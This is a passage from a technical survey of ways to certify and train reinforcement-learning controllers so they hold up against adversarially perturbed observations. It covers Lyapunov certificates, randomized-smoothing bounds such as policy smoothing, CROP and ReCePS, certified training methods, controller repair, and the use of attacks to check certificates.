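Encoding the ReLUs exactly removes the slack from the relaxation, leaving only the slack from the template's shape and the nonlinear terms. But it also brings back the search over on/off patterns, which must be repeated for every face of the template at every time step. Hu and colleagues say a similar mixed-integer method scales poorly with the size of the network and with the volume and dimension of the starting set. The computed sets are also not guaranteed to stop growing, and if they don't, the user learns nothing about whether the agent is safe.

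### Lyapunov certificates

An invariant set shows that the system stays within limits. It doesn't show that a drone settles into a hover, since the drone could wobble inside the set for ever. For that, control engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$, which acts like a measure of remaining energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

$$V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t)\qquad\text{for every state in the region except the target.}$$

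Suppose the condition holds wherever $V \le \rho$ for some number $\rho$, and this region is bounded and lies inside the checked area. Then the region is invariant, and if the closed loop is continuous, every trajectory in the region converges to the target.

With $V=x^2$ in the one-state system, the next value is at most $(0.5|x|+0.1)^2$, which is below $x^2$ exactly when $|x|>0.2$. So the system is certain to approach the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, but the bound doesn't show whether it converges further inside that interval. In larger problems too, the true decrease in $V$ shrinks towards zero near the target, so any fixed slack in the bound eventually exceeds it. A proof may have to treat a small region around the target separately.

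Since the condition concerns only one step, an ordinary network verifier can check it. α,β-CROWN can treat the controller, the equations of motion and $V$ (often a neural network itself) as one function from the current state to the change in $V$. It then uses branch and bound to prove that this function is negative over a region. Error doesn't build up over time because the method doesn't compute a sequence of sets. But the proof has to cover the entire region, and someone must first find a suitable $V$.

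Two benchmarks in the verification competition from the previous section, the quadrotor stability problems and the safety certificates for control tasks, are one-step problems of this kind. α,β-CROWN solved both completely, but their systems have at most six inputs. The largest system verified in ARCH-COMP has 12 states, and Reach-LP handled a linear system with 270, but those results cover only a few seconds or steps.

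## Statistical certificates for the total reward

None of the networks in the closed-loop competition had more than 12 inputs, while an agent that plays an Atari game takes in thousands of pixels per frame. Statistical methods can handle an agent of that size because they don't analyse the network. They add random noise to every observation, run the noisy controller many times, and work out from the results how much harm an attacker could do. This technique, called randomized smoothing, works because a small deliberate error is hard to tell apart from noise already there.

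### The basic bound

For a single reading, the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input and succeeds with probability $p$. We want to know how low the success rate can go if an attacker shifts the reading by some $\delta$ of Euclidean (ℓ2) length $B$.

Only $p$ is known about the controller, so the bound has to assume the worst about the rest. The controller succeeds on some region of noisy readings, and the worst region is the one that loses the most probability when the centre of the noise moves. If $z$ is a noisy reading measured from the original centre, the attack multiplies its probability density by

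$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}z-B^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region therefore consists of all readings below some cut-off $k$ in that direction, because the attack makes those the rarest. (Statisticians know this step as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) The region had probability $p$ before the attack, so $\Phi(k/\sigma)=p$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the shift its probability is

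$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-B}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The network's weights, its size and the number of inputs don't appear anywhere in this formula.

### A whole episode against an attacker who adapts

If the attacker fixes every shift in advance, the same argument applies to an entire episode. The readings form one long vector with Gaussian noise on every entry, and $B$ limits the combined length of the shifts, $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B$.

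A real attacker can watch the agent, though. Each action gives away something about the noise the agent has just drawn, and the attacker can aim the next shift accordingly. The noisy readings then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, and the simple proof fails. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the bound holds anyway:

1. An attacker who acts at random does no more damage than the best fixed rule would, so it is enough to consider fixed rules.
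2. Take the last two shifts, with everything before them held constant. In the worst case only their combined length matters, so the attacker loses nothing by spending it all on the earlier one.
3. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first reading, which is the problem already solved.

They also describe a one-step game in which the attacker does exactly as much damage as the bound allows, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the game or the policy.

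### A worked example

Suppose a cart-pole controller with noise of $\sigma=0.2$ keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in 9,900 of 10,000 simulated episodes. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit then gives a success probability of $p\ge0.988$ with 95% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.988)=2.257$.

| Total attack budget $B$ | Certified chance of success | Length of each shift if spread evenly over 200 steps |
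|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.007 |
| 0.195 | 90% | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.028 |
| 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.071 |

The certified radius for a 90% success rate is therefore 0.195, which is small for the total perturbation over a whole episode. The attack used to test CARRL on cart-pole changes all four inputs by 0.075 at every step, so its total perturbation over 200 steps has a Euclidean norm of 2.1.

Running more episodes increases the certified radius only a little. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, the certified success rate falls to one half at $B=3.4\sigma$. A million episodes without a failure would increase that radius only to $4.5\sigma$. Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the controller perform worse.

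The bound also extends to average reward. In cart-pole the reward is the number of steps survived, so its mean is the sum of the chances of surviving to each step. Kumar and colleagues bound each of the 200 chances with 99.975% confidence, so that all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, and then add the bounds. For other games they put a confidence band around the whole distribution of rewards.

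### What policy smoothing achieved

Kumar and colleagues call the method policy smoothing. They trained agents with noise and then ran 10,000 noisy episodes in each of four environments: cart-pole, Freeway, a version of Pong that ends after one point, and Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. Mountain Car has a continuous control input, but this doesn't affect the certificate, which concerns only the reward.

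For cart-pole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agents' certified average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The cart-pole comparison slightly favors the smoothed agent, because the undefended agent took five frames as input and was much easier to attack than one that took a single frame. An attack on the smoothed agents reduced their reward far less than the certificates allow. It isn't clear whether the bound is loose for these games or the attack was weak.

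The method failed on a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The worst case behind the bound is a game in which one early error ruins the rest, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the ones before it. The attack budget needed to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of points played, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

At the reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take 20 to 33 minutes for cart-pole and nearly four hours for Freeway. These episodes all run before deployment, after which the controller only has to draw one noise sample per reading.

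### CROP: certified actions and a search over trajectories

*CROP* can also smooth the Q-values themselves. It averages each action's Q-value over 10,000 noisy copies of the reading and takes the action with the highest average. Rescale the averages so that the network's Q-values run from 0 to 1, and call the two highest $q_1$ and $q_2$. The action then stays the same for every error of ℓ2 length below

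$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

because an error of length $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ by the same amount.

In the original running example, the Q-values lie between −0.3 and 0.5. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, action 1 has an average Q-value of 0.201. After rescaling, the averages are 0.626 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Exact averages would correctly give an infinite radius, since action 1 is better for every $x$. With 10,000 samples, each rescaled average has a margin of error of 0.012 at 95% confidence, and the radius drops to 1.27, which covers the box from −1 to 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is only 0.60, which does not cover the box.

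On Freeway, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a network trained by the method of Oikarinen and colleagues reached a certified radius of 1.6 at $\sigma=1$. Networks trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues exceeded 2.0 at $\sigma=4$. An ordinarily trained network had a small certified radius at every noise level, and its play got worse quickly as the noise increased.

To certify total reward, *CROP* also computes a radius for each alternative action. It then runs the trajectory search described in the first section for a given error size $\varepsilon$ per reading. To save computation, it raises $\varepsilon$ gradually so that it can reuse earlier branches, and it drops a branch once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, which works only if rewards are never negative. The search needs a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states, and the result holds for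 one starting state.

Over 200 steps of Freeway, the network trained by Oikarinen and colleagues' method was guaranteed to score at least 2 points against errors of length 1.2 per frame with $\sigma=0.75$, but only 1 point with $\sigma=1$. The searches took from a few hours to five days. *CROP* searched only ten steps ahead for cart-pole and a highway driving task. It also certified CARRL controllers on these two tasks, and they did well on cart-pole at higher noise levels.

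Each state's certificate holds with 95% confidence, so $N$ of them hold together with confidence of only $0.95^N$. *CROP* argues that $N$ is small because attackers can usually disturb only a few steps, but its threat model lets them disturb every step, and over 200 steps the joint confidence falls to about 0.00004. Requiring 99.975% confidence at each of 200 states restores the joint confidence to about 95% and widens the sampling margin by only two-thirds.

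The problems at deployment are harder to fix. The controller has to average over new noise samples at every decision, and running the network 10,000 times took 2 to 9 seconds on a GPU. Near the edge of the certified radius, the new samples can also lead the controller to choose a different action by chance.

*CROP* has a cheaper certificate for the median reward, which draws one noise sample per step as policy smoothing does. If the attacker may shift each of $H$ readings by $\varepsilon$, the total budget is $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, and the certified median is the reward at the percentile

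$$p'=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the noisy runs. *CROP* warns that its proof doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the noise. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues closes that gap, because it applies to the same noisy policy with $B=\varepsilon\sqrt H$. The certificate still runs out quickly. With 500 steps, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, it gives no bound at all once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $0.15\sigma$.

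### ReCePS and other attack limits

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the mean reward by convex optimisation. Let $P$ be the distribution of episodes with noise but no attack. An attack changes it to some other distribution, and the limit on the attack keeps the two close. *ReCePS* looks for the lowest mean reward among all distributions within a distance $\epsilon_D$ of $P$, measured by an f-divergence, which is the average of a convex function $f$ of the ratio between the two distributions. The dual of this problem has only two variables:

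$$\max_{\nu>0,\;\eta}\ \nu\Big(\eta-\mathbb E_P\big[f^*(\eta+\epsilon_D-J/\nu)\big]\Big),$$

where $J$ is an episode's total reward and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. As with the multipliers in the dual LP solvers, any allowed $\nu$ and $\eta$ give a valid bound. *ReCePS* can therefore choose them using 1,000 episodes and then estimate the bound from 10,000 new ones, with 99% confidence.

Mu and colleagues report that *ReCePS* certifies higher rewards than policy smoothing on cart-pole and especially on Freeway, with the difference shrinking as $\sigma$ grows. They also argue that its bound is never looser, but if the distribution of rewards were known exactly, it would never be tighter. Both bounds depend on the policy only through that distribution, and the policy-smoothing bound is exact for the worst game that produces it. The set *ReCePS* searches includes the attack on that game,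 so its minimum can't be higher than the policy-smoothing bound. The reported gain must come from how each method handles sampling error, or from the implementation.

*ReCePS* also covers attacks with a limited ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 length never exceeds the ℓ1 length, so an ℓ2 certificate already covers every ℓ1 attack of the same size, which limits the benefit of a separate ℓ1 certificate. A third version limits the number of actions an attacker can replace, and it requires the controller itself to take the worst action with a fixed probability.

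### Certifying a risk-averse objective

A high average can hide occasional disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends *ReCePS* to the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta J}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb E[J]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}[J],\qquad \beta<0 .$$

Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is 0.5, but with $\beta=-0.6$ the utility is 0.426. A policy that always earns 0.5 has a utility of 0.5.

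The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, with the informal justification that an early error affects everything later. This assumption is harmless for ℓ2 attacks, since Kumar and colleagues proved that an attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget over several observations. It is also harmless for ℓ1 attacks, because the paper derives its ℓ1 bound from the ℓ2 one. The paper also corrects the distance limit for ℓ1 attacks printed in *ReCePS*, which wouldn't be zero even with no attack.

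The tests used Lunar Lander with $\sigma=0.05$, cart-pole with $\sigma=0.2$, and a machine-maintenance problem with $\sigma=0.5$. In all three, policies trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, mainly at larger attack budgets. In the maintenance problem, a risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a misread level of wear is less likely to change its decision. Training with too much risk aversion lowered the bounds.

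The Lunar Lander results need some care because the budgets go up to 1, which is 20 times the noise. At that ratio, the basic bound reduces even a 99.99% chance of success to practically zero, so a valid certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest reward the policy could get.

### How these compare with bounds from linear programming

| Method | What it certifies | Limit on the attack | Extra work per decision |
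|---|---|---|---|
| *CROP*, single action | The action does not change | ℓ2, each reading | 10,000 network runs |
| *CROP*, tree search | Lowest total reward from one start | ℓ2, each reading | 10,000 network runs |
| *CROP*, percentile | Median total reward | ℓ2, each reading | One noise sample |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mean reward, or the chance of reaching a given reward | ℓ2, whole episode | One noise sample |
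| Mu and colleagues | Mean reward | ℓ2 or ℓ1, whole episode; number of changed actions | One noise sample (or random action) |
| Risk-sensitive extension | Exponential utility of the reward | ℓ2 or ℓ1, whole episode | One noise sample |
| Linear program or linear propagation | Limits on the network's output | Usually a box, each reading | 139 programs, or about 1.5 ms of propagation, for the pedestrian network |

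The statistical certificates apply only to the smoothed policy and give no guarantee for the original network without noise. An LP bound applies to the network as trained and is always correct apart from rounding error, whereas a procedure with 95% confidence may produce a false certificate up to one time in twenty. Most of the statistical guarantees are also averages over episodes. A certified success rate of 90% allows one crash in ten episodes, so it can't replace a proof that no starting state leads to a crash.

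The statistical methods need no access to the weights and work with any architecture, including large image networks. They also bound the reward the agent earns, at least in the simulator, while CARRL's certificate applies to the network's estimate of that reward. Policy smoothing works without the equations for the controlled system that closed-loop proofs need, but it has to run the system many thousands of times.

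The certified radii are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Errors of up to $\varepsilon$ on each of $n$ inputs can reach a total ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{nH}$ over $H$ steps, so a certificate for the total length needs at least that radius to cover them. For the pedestrian robot, errors of up to 0.1 metres in two coordinates over 100 steps require a radius of 1.4. For frames of 84 by 84 pixels, errors of up to one grey level out of 255 in every pixel over 100 frames require 3.3.

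Converting the ball to a box is no fairer. *CROP* gives a Freeway frame as 210 by 160 pixels in three colours. At that size, a ball of radius 1.6 contains a box of half-width 0.005, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, which makes the certificate look weak. But the ball also allows one colour value of one pixel to change from 0 to 1, which no box of that width does. Units are mixed here too, because the ℓ2 length in cart-pole combines metres with radians unless the inputs are rescaled first. Even after these conversions, the two numbers would describe different controllers, the network and its noisy version.

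## Training policies that are easier to certify

Unlike the statistical bounds of the previous section, linear programming bounds depend on the network's weights, so a designer can tighten them by changing the network instead of the method. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) note that networks for the same task can have very different verification results even when they differ only in their weights.

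### Two networks for one function

In the running example, action 1 has $Q(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. Its exact minimum is 0, but the full LP gives −0.25 and interval arithmetic gives −0.5. Another network computes the same function:

$$Q(x)=0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big).$$

The inner neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the outer neuron's pre-activation is between −0.5 and 0.5 and its output is between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore puts $Q$ between 0 and 0.5, which is the exact range. Both networks have two unstable neurons, but the interval bound is loose only for the first, because only the first subtracts one neuron's output from another's when both depend on $x$.

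Training can also help by leaving fewer neurons unstable. Smaller weights narrow the pre-activation bounds, which shrinks the triangles, and they multiply the remaining error by less in later layers. Scaling down only the output layer's weights doesn't make a policy easier to certify, because the gaps between the actions' Q-values shrink by the same factor as the bounds.

### Training against falsified readings

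Zhang and colleagues start from the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The new version adds an adversary, which replaces each true state $s$ with a reading from $B(s)$. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

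Finding the best policy is harder, and a best policy may not exist. In the three-state toy problem, a policy that always takes the first action has a value of 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. A policy that acts at random has a value of 50 from every state. No policy does at least as well as both of these from every state.

Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how much an adversary can take away from a given policy:

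$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

$D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change, on a scale from 0 to 1. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The inequality justifies penalising that change during training, but it's a poor certificate because the bound is so loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, while the total discounted reward can't exceed $100\,R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005.

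The penalty depends on the learning algorithm:

| Method | Kind of policy | Penalty at each sampled state |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Highest Q-value | Largest lead that another action could gain over the chosen one |
| SA-DDPG | One continuous action | Largest possible shift in the action |
| SA-PPO | Gaussian distribution over actions | Largest squared shift in the mean action, scaled by the variances |

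Each penalty is itself a worst case over the box, so computing it exactly is as hard as certifying the policy. A gradient-based attack gives an estimate that may be too low. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound. For SA-DQN, let $u_a(s)$ be a certified upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ over the box, where $a^*$ is the chosen action. The penalty is then

$$\max\Big\{\max_{a\ne a^*}u_a(s),\,-c\Big\},$$

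with a small positive margin $c$. Once every $u_a(s)$ is at or below zero, the state has an unchanged-action certificate.

The penalty trains the network to have tighter bounds as well as to perform the task. In the running example, Fast-Lin's bound allows action 2 to lead by up to $-0.3-(-0.5)=0.2$, although action 1 is always better. Training with the penalty therefore keeps changing the weights until the bound falls. Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a backward pass like CROWN's, and gradually raised ε from zero during training.

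### A high score under attack without a proof

The Atari results show that a policy's robustness can differ from the robustness that can be proved. The attacker could change every pixel by one grey level out of 255. The ordinary RoadRunner scores come from a later comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Game | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Attack-based penalty, attacked | Relaxation-based penalty, clean | Relaxation-based penalty, attacked | Its certified actions |
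|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 23.7 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Pong, agents trained with either penalty got a perfect score under attack. But the agent trained with the attack-based penalty had no certified actions in any game, while relaxation-based training made it possible to certify every action in Pong. Relaxation-based training lowered the clean score by about 12% in Freeway and 6% in BankHeist. Training on one GPU took about 15 hours for an ordinary agent, 40 with the attack-based penalty and 50 with the relaxation-based penalty.

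For continuous actions, the certificate limits how far the action can move. On a simulated hopping robot, how the network was trained affected this limit far more than the bounding method did. Interval bounds confined the SA-DDPG agent's actions to ranges averaging 0.025, out of a full width of 2. For the ordinary agent, the average was 1.448 even with CROWN, a much tighter bounding method.

These limits are a poor guide to reward, though. On an inverted pendulum, the SA-DDPG agent kept its perfect score of 1,000 under every attack, while the ordinary agent's score fell to 92. Yet the certified range shrank only from 0.992 to 0.787. For SA-PPO on the hopping robot, the certified limit on the change in action probabilities allows a total variation distance of up to 0.25, which is about fifty times too large for the reward inequality to be informative.

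The certifiable agent doesn't always score best under attack. On a simulated humanoid, the ordinary PPO agent scored 884 under the strongest attack. Training with the relaxation raised that to 4,690, but training with a randomised gradient search raised it to 6,074. Both methods also improved the score without an attack.

### RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL

RADIAL-RL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, penalises overlap between the certified Q-value ranges of different actions. For a chosen action $a$ and another action $y$, the penalty is

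$$D\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D\Big),\qquad D=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

The factor $D$ keeps the penalty for overlap small when the two actions are almost equally good. With interval bounds in the running example, action 2 has a value of −0.3 and incurs a penalty of $0.3\times0.35=0.105$. If its value were −0.01, the ranges would overlap more, but the penalty would be only about 0.005.

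RADIAL-RL uses interval bounds throughout, and training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. It can also yield the same proofs that a perturbation leaves the chosen action unchanged. On RoadRunner, 99.4% of its actions were certified, compared with 60.2% for SA-DQN. However, the certified share at one ε is a poor guide to performance at a larger one. In Pong, RADIAL-RL had the lower share, 89% compared with 100%, but under a larger attack of five grey levels it still scored 21, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75.

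Robust training can also lower reward with little benefit. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, RADIAL-RL scored 4,724 without an attack, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO. The PPO agent stayed ahead until the attack level exceeded 0.075, though it was far behind at 0.15.

WocaR-RL, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, addresses a weakness of both methods. A policy may be hard to mislead at each step and still choose a route where one slip is disastrous. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic towards

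$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\hat A(s')}\underline Q(s',a'),$$

where $\hat A(s')$ contains every action that the certified bounds leave possible at the next state. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high value under this critic. It also penalises changes of action more heavily at states where the choice matters most.

If the critic solved this equation exactly, it would give a lower bound on the reward under attack. In practice it's a neural network fitted to samples, so its values are estimates and WocaR-RL doesn't certify total reward. Its advantage is in scores against a trained attacker, shown here for errors of up to three grey levels:

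| Method | Training time | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | — | −19.0 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 35 hours | 18.7 | 489 |
| RADIAL-RL | 17 hours | 13.2 | 508 |
| WocaR-RL | 18 hours | 19.7 | 754 |

Without an attack, it scored 1,220 in BankHeist, about 7% below the ordinary agent. RADIAL-RL had scored a perfect 21 in Pong against a simpler attack of the same size, so a good score under attack is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attack is strong.

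These training methods don't cover errors outside the chosen box. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary agents can withstand changes in brightness, contrast or rotation better than agents trained with SA-DQN's penalty or RADIAL-RL. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" because training gives no certificate for data the network hasn't seen, so certifying each new reading still requires computing a bound for it.

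### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

For image classifiers, the tightest bound that is practical to compute is often not the best one to train with. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations. They measured the tightness of each relaxation separately on an ordinarily trained network, where a higher score means that the relaxation certifies more.

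| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| CROWN with interval bounds for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is always tighter could never do worse. The problem must therefore be in the search for good weights, and they propose two reasons for it.

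One is that the certified bound can be discontinuous in the network's parameters, because CROWN's usual rule switches a neuron's lower slope from 0 to 1 when $u$ overtakes $|l|$. The first neuron of the running example is exactly at that point, so a tiny change in its bias moves the certified bound from about −0.5 to about −1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

The other reason is sensitivity to the weights. Fast-Lin's bound has no such jumps, but it depends on the weights in a more complicated way, so its gradient is reliable only for very small steps. Interval bounds are both continuous and less sensitive. Experiments on several datasets and architectures support this explanation, but attempts to improve one property of a relaxation often made another worse.

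The paradox doesn't seem to have been tested directly in reinforcement learning. RADIAL-RL, which uses interval bounds, beat SA-DQN, which uses a tighter mixture of bounds, on RoadRunner, but the two methods also use different penalties. A proper test would hold the penalty fixed and change only the relaxation. Without such a test, the WocaR-RL paper's suggestion that a tighter relaxation might improve its agents is a guess.

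Training with the full LP would be slow in any case. At the earlier rough estimate of 27 ms per state for the pedestrian network, an update on 32 states would take 0.9 seconds, and a million updates would take ten days.

### Training on whole sets

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, aim at closed-loop proofs with continuous actions. They represent the possible readings as a zonotope, a centre $c$ plus a combination of fixed vectors called generators:

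$$\{\,c+G\beta:\ \text{every }\beta_i\in[-1,1]\,\}.$$

The method passes this set through the policy to enclose the possible actions, then passes both sets through the critic. The critic's loss is

$$\tfrac12(c_Q-y)^2+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\ln(\text{width of the output set}),$$

where $c_Q$ is the centre of the critic's output set, $y$ is the usual learning target and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a narrow set earns as much as halving a wide one. The policy's update similarly moves the centre towards higher value while shrinking the sets. The earlier supervised method, *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), measures size by the Frobenius norm of $G$, since the volume of a zonotope is expensive to compute.

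Wendl and colleagues used several tools to verify the resulting agents after training, and could do so for input errors up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. The set-trained navigation controller in the closed-loop competition was also much quicker to verify than the conventionally trained one.

The extra work in training comes from the generators. The pedestrian network has two uncertain inputs, so the set starts with two generators and can gain one for every unstable neuron, up to 130. The set passes through each ReLU as in DeepZ, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. Training with this relaxation can evidently produce a useful controller, even though it produced a poor digit classifier.

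### Training a controller with its Lyapunov function

A stability proof needs a function $V$ that falls at every step, and a controller trained only for reward may not have one that anybody can find. Joint training adjusts the controller and $V$ together, and Li and colleagues describe two ways to do it. Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for states where $V$ fails to fall, adds them to the training data, retrains and repeats. Certified training minimises a certified bound on the change in $V$ over whole regions. The designer can build $V$ to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so training only has to make it fall.

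*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines certified training with splitting. A one-state example shows why splitting helps. Let $x'=0.5x$ and $V=x^2$, with $x$ between 1 and 3. $V$ falls by at least 0.75 at each step, but bounding $V(x')$ and $V(x)$ separately with intervals allows it to rise by as much as $2.25-1=1.25$. Training on that bound would penalize the controller for an increase that can't happen. Splitting the range into four equal pieces gives a negative upper bound on the change in $V$ for every piece, the largest being −0.44.

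Neither approach proves anything until a verifier has checked the trained policy and $V$ together over the whole region. If the check succeeds, it proves stability, which is a much stronger result than a better score under attack. However, training requires computing more bounds, and a fast-falling $V$ does not guarantee high reward.

### Controllers built for verification, and repair

Tian and colleagues change the architecture instead of the loss. They divide the state space into a grid, and a network assigns each cell the coefficients of a linear rule, $a=b+c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n$. The controller is exactly linear inside each cell, so it needs no relaxation there. These controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks and were up to 438 times faster to verify. The method also worked on a system with 12 state variables. However, the proof must still allow for error in the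 equations of motion, and a fine grid has an enormous number of cells in high dimensions.

A grid also makes it possible to repair a policy when a proof fails. The repair often has to change an action earlier than the last one before a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 6 m/s, 10 metres from a wall, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 9 metres to stop. If it coasts for one second, it has only 4 metres left and can't avoid the wall, so the repair has to change the decision to coast.

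Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this reasoning in a method called ReachECO:

1. Compute reachable sets forwards until one of them leads to an unsafe state.
2. Search for other actions that would keep every state in the failing box safe.
3. If none exist, go back one step and look for actions that stay safe for one step longer.
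4. Combine the changes, resolving conflicts where two repairs need different actions in the same cell.
5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step affected.

Kresse and colleagues use controllers that compile into Boolean circuits, so a repair changes the controller only in the chosen cells, whereas retraining could introduce new failures in places that were safe before. Their method, ReachECO, repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, two-dimensional docking and a two-dimensional car.

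A successful repair comes with a proof that the controller is safe up to a stated time, or indefinitely if the reachable sets stop growing. The procedure always terminates, and with an exhaustive search it finds a repair whenever one exists within its overestimated reachable sets and list of allowed actions. If it finds none, it returns "unknown", though a repair may still exist. The procedure doesn't apply directly to an ordinary ReLU network, because changing one weight can alter the action across much of the state space.

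## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A certificate can be too loose to be useful, false because of a rounding error or a bug, or true only of a network that differs from the deployed one. Attacking the controller takes less work than any other check, and it can expose all three problems if the attack runs on the deployed code.

### Bracketing the worst case with an attack

Running the network on any state in the box gives a Q-value at or above the true minimum. The lowest Q-value an attack can find and the certified bound therefore bracket the true minimum:

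$$\underline Q(\hat s,a)\ \le\ Q_L(\hat s,a)\ \le\ Q(s_{\text{attack}},a).$$

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly steps the input to lower the Q-value, and moves it back to the edge of the box whenever a step takes it outside. When only two or three inputs are uncertain, sampling a fine grid also works well.

In the running example, the minimum Q-value of action 1 is 0, but PGD misses it if it starts at $x=0.7$. The Q-value is constant at 0.5 around that point, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. A quarter of the box is flat like this, so one random start fails a quarter of the time, and ten random starts all fail about one time in a million.

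| Certified bound | Lowest attack value | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The bound is exact | None |
| −0.25 | 0 | Loose bound or weak attack | Split the box and see whether the bound rises |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | Loose bound, weak attack or both | Restart the attack from more points |
| 0.1 | 0 | The certificate is false | Find the error before using the tool again |

A result like the last row points to a verifier error only if the attack's input lies inside the box. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed a small tolerance on this condition, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet the specification exactly. They also recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software instead of using the output each tool reported.

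A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, however strong the attack is. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers to contain 206 counterexamples that attacks miss. They kept only counterexamples that were missed by both PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a second suite of attacks. In the two networks they examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly, in boxes with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.5. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide counterexamples, so these networks are an extreme case.

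An attack on a closed loop also has to be planned over time. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, disturbed the angle reading of a simulated cart-pole by up to 0.07 degrees. Over a million steps of random errors, the pole never tilted more than 0.073 degrees. A sequence of 2,500 errors, timed to excite the loop's natural oscillation, tilted it 0.44 degrees. Testing only with random errors would have underestimated the worst case by a factor of six.

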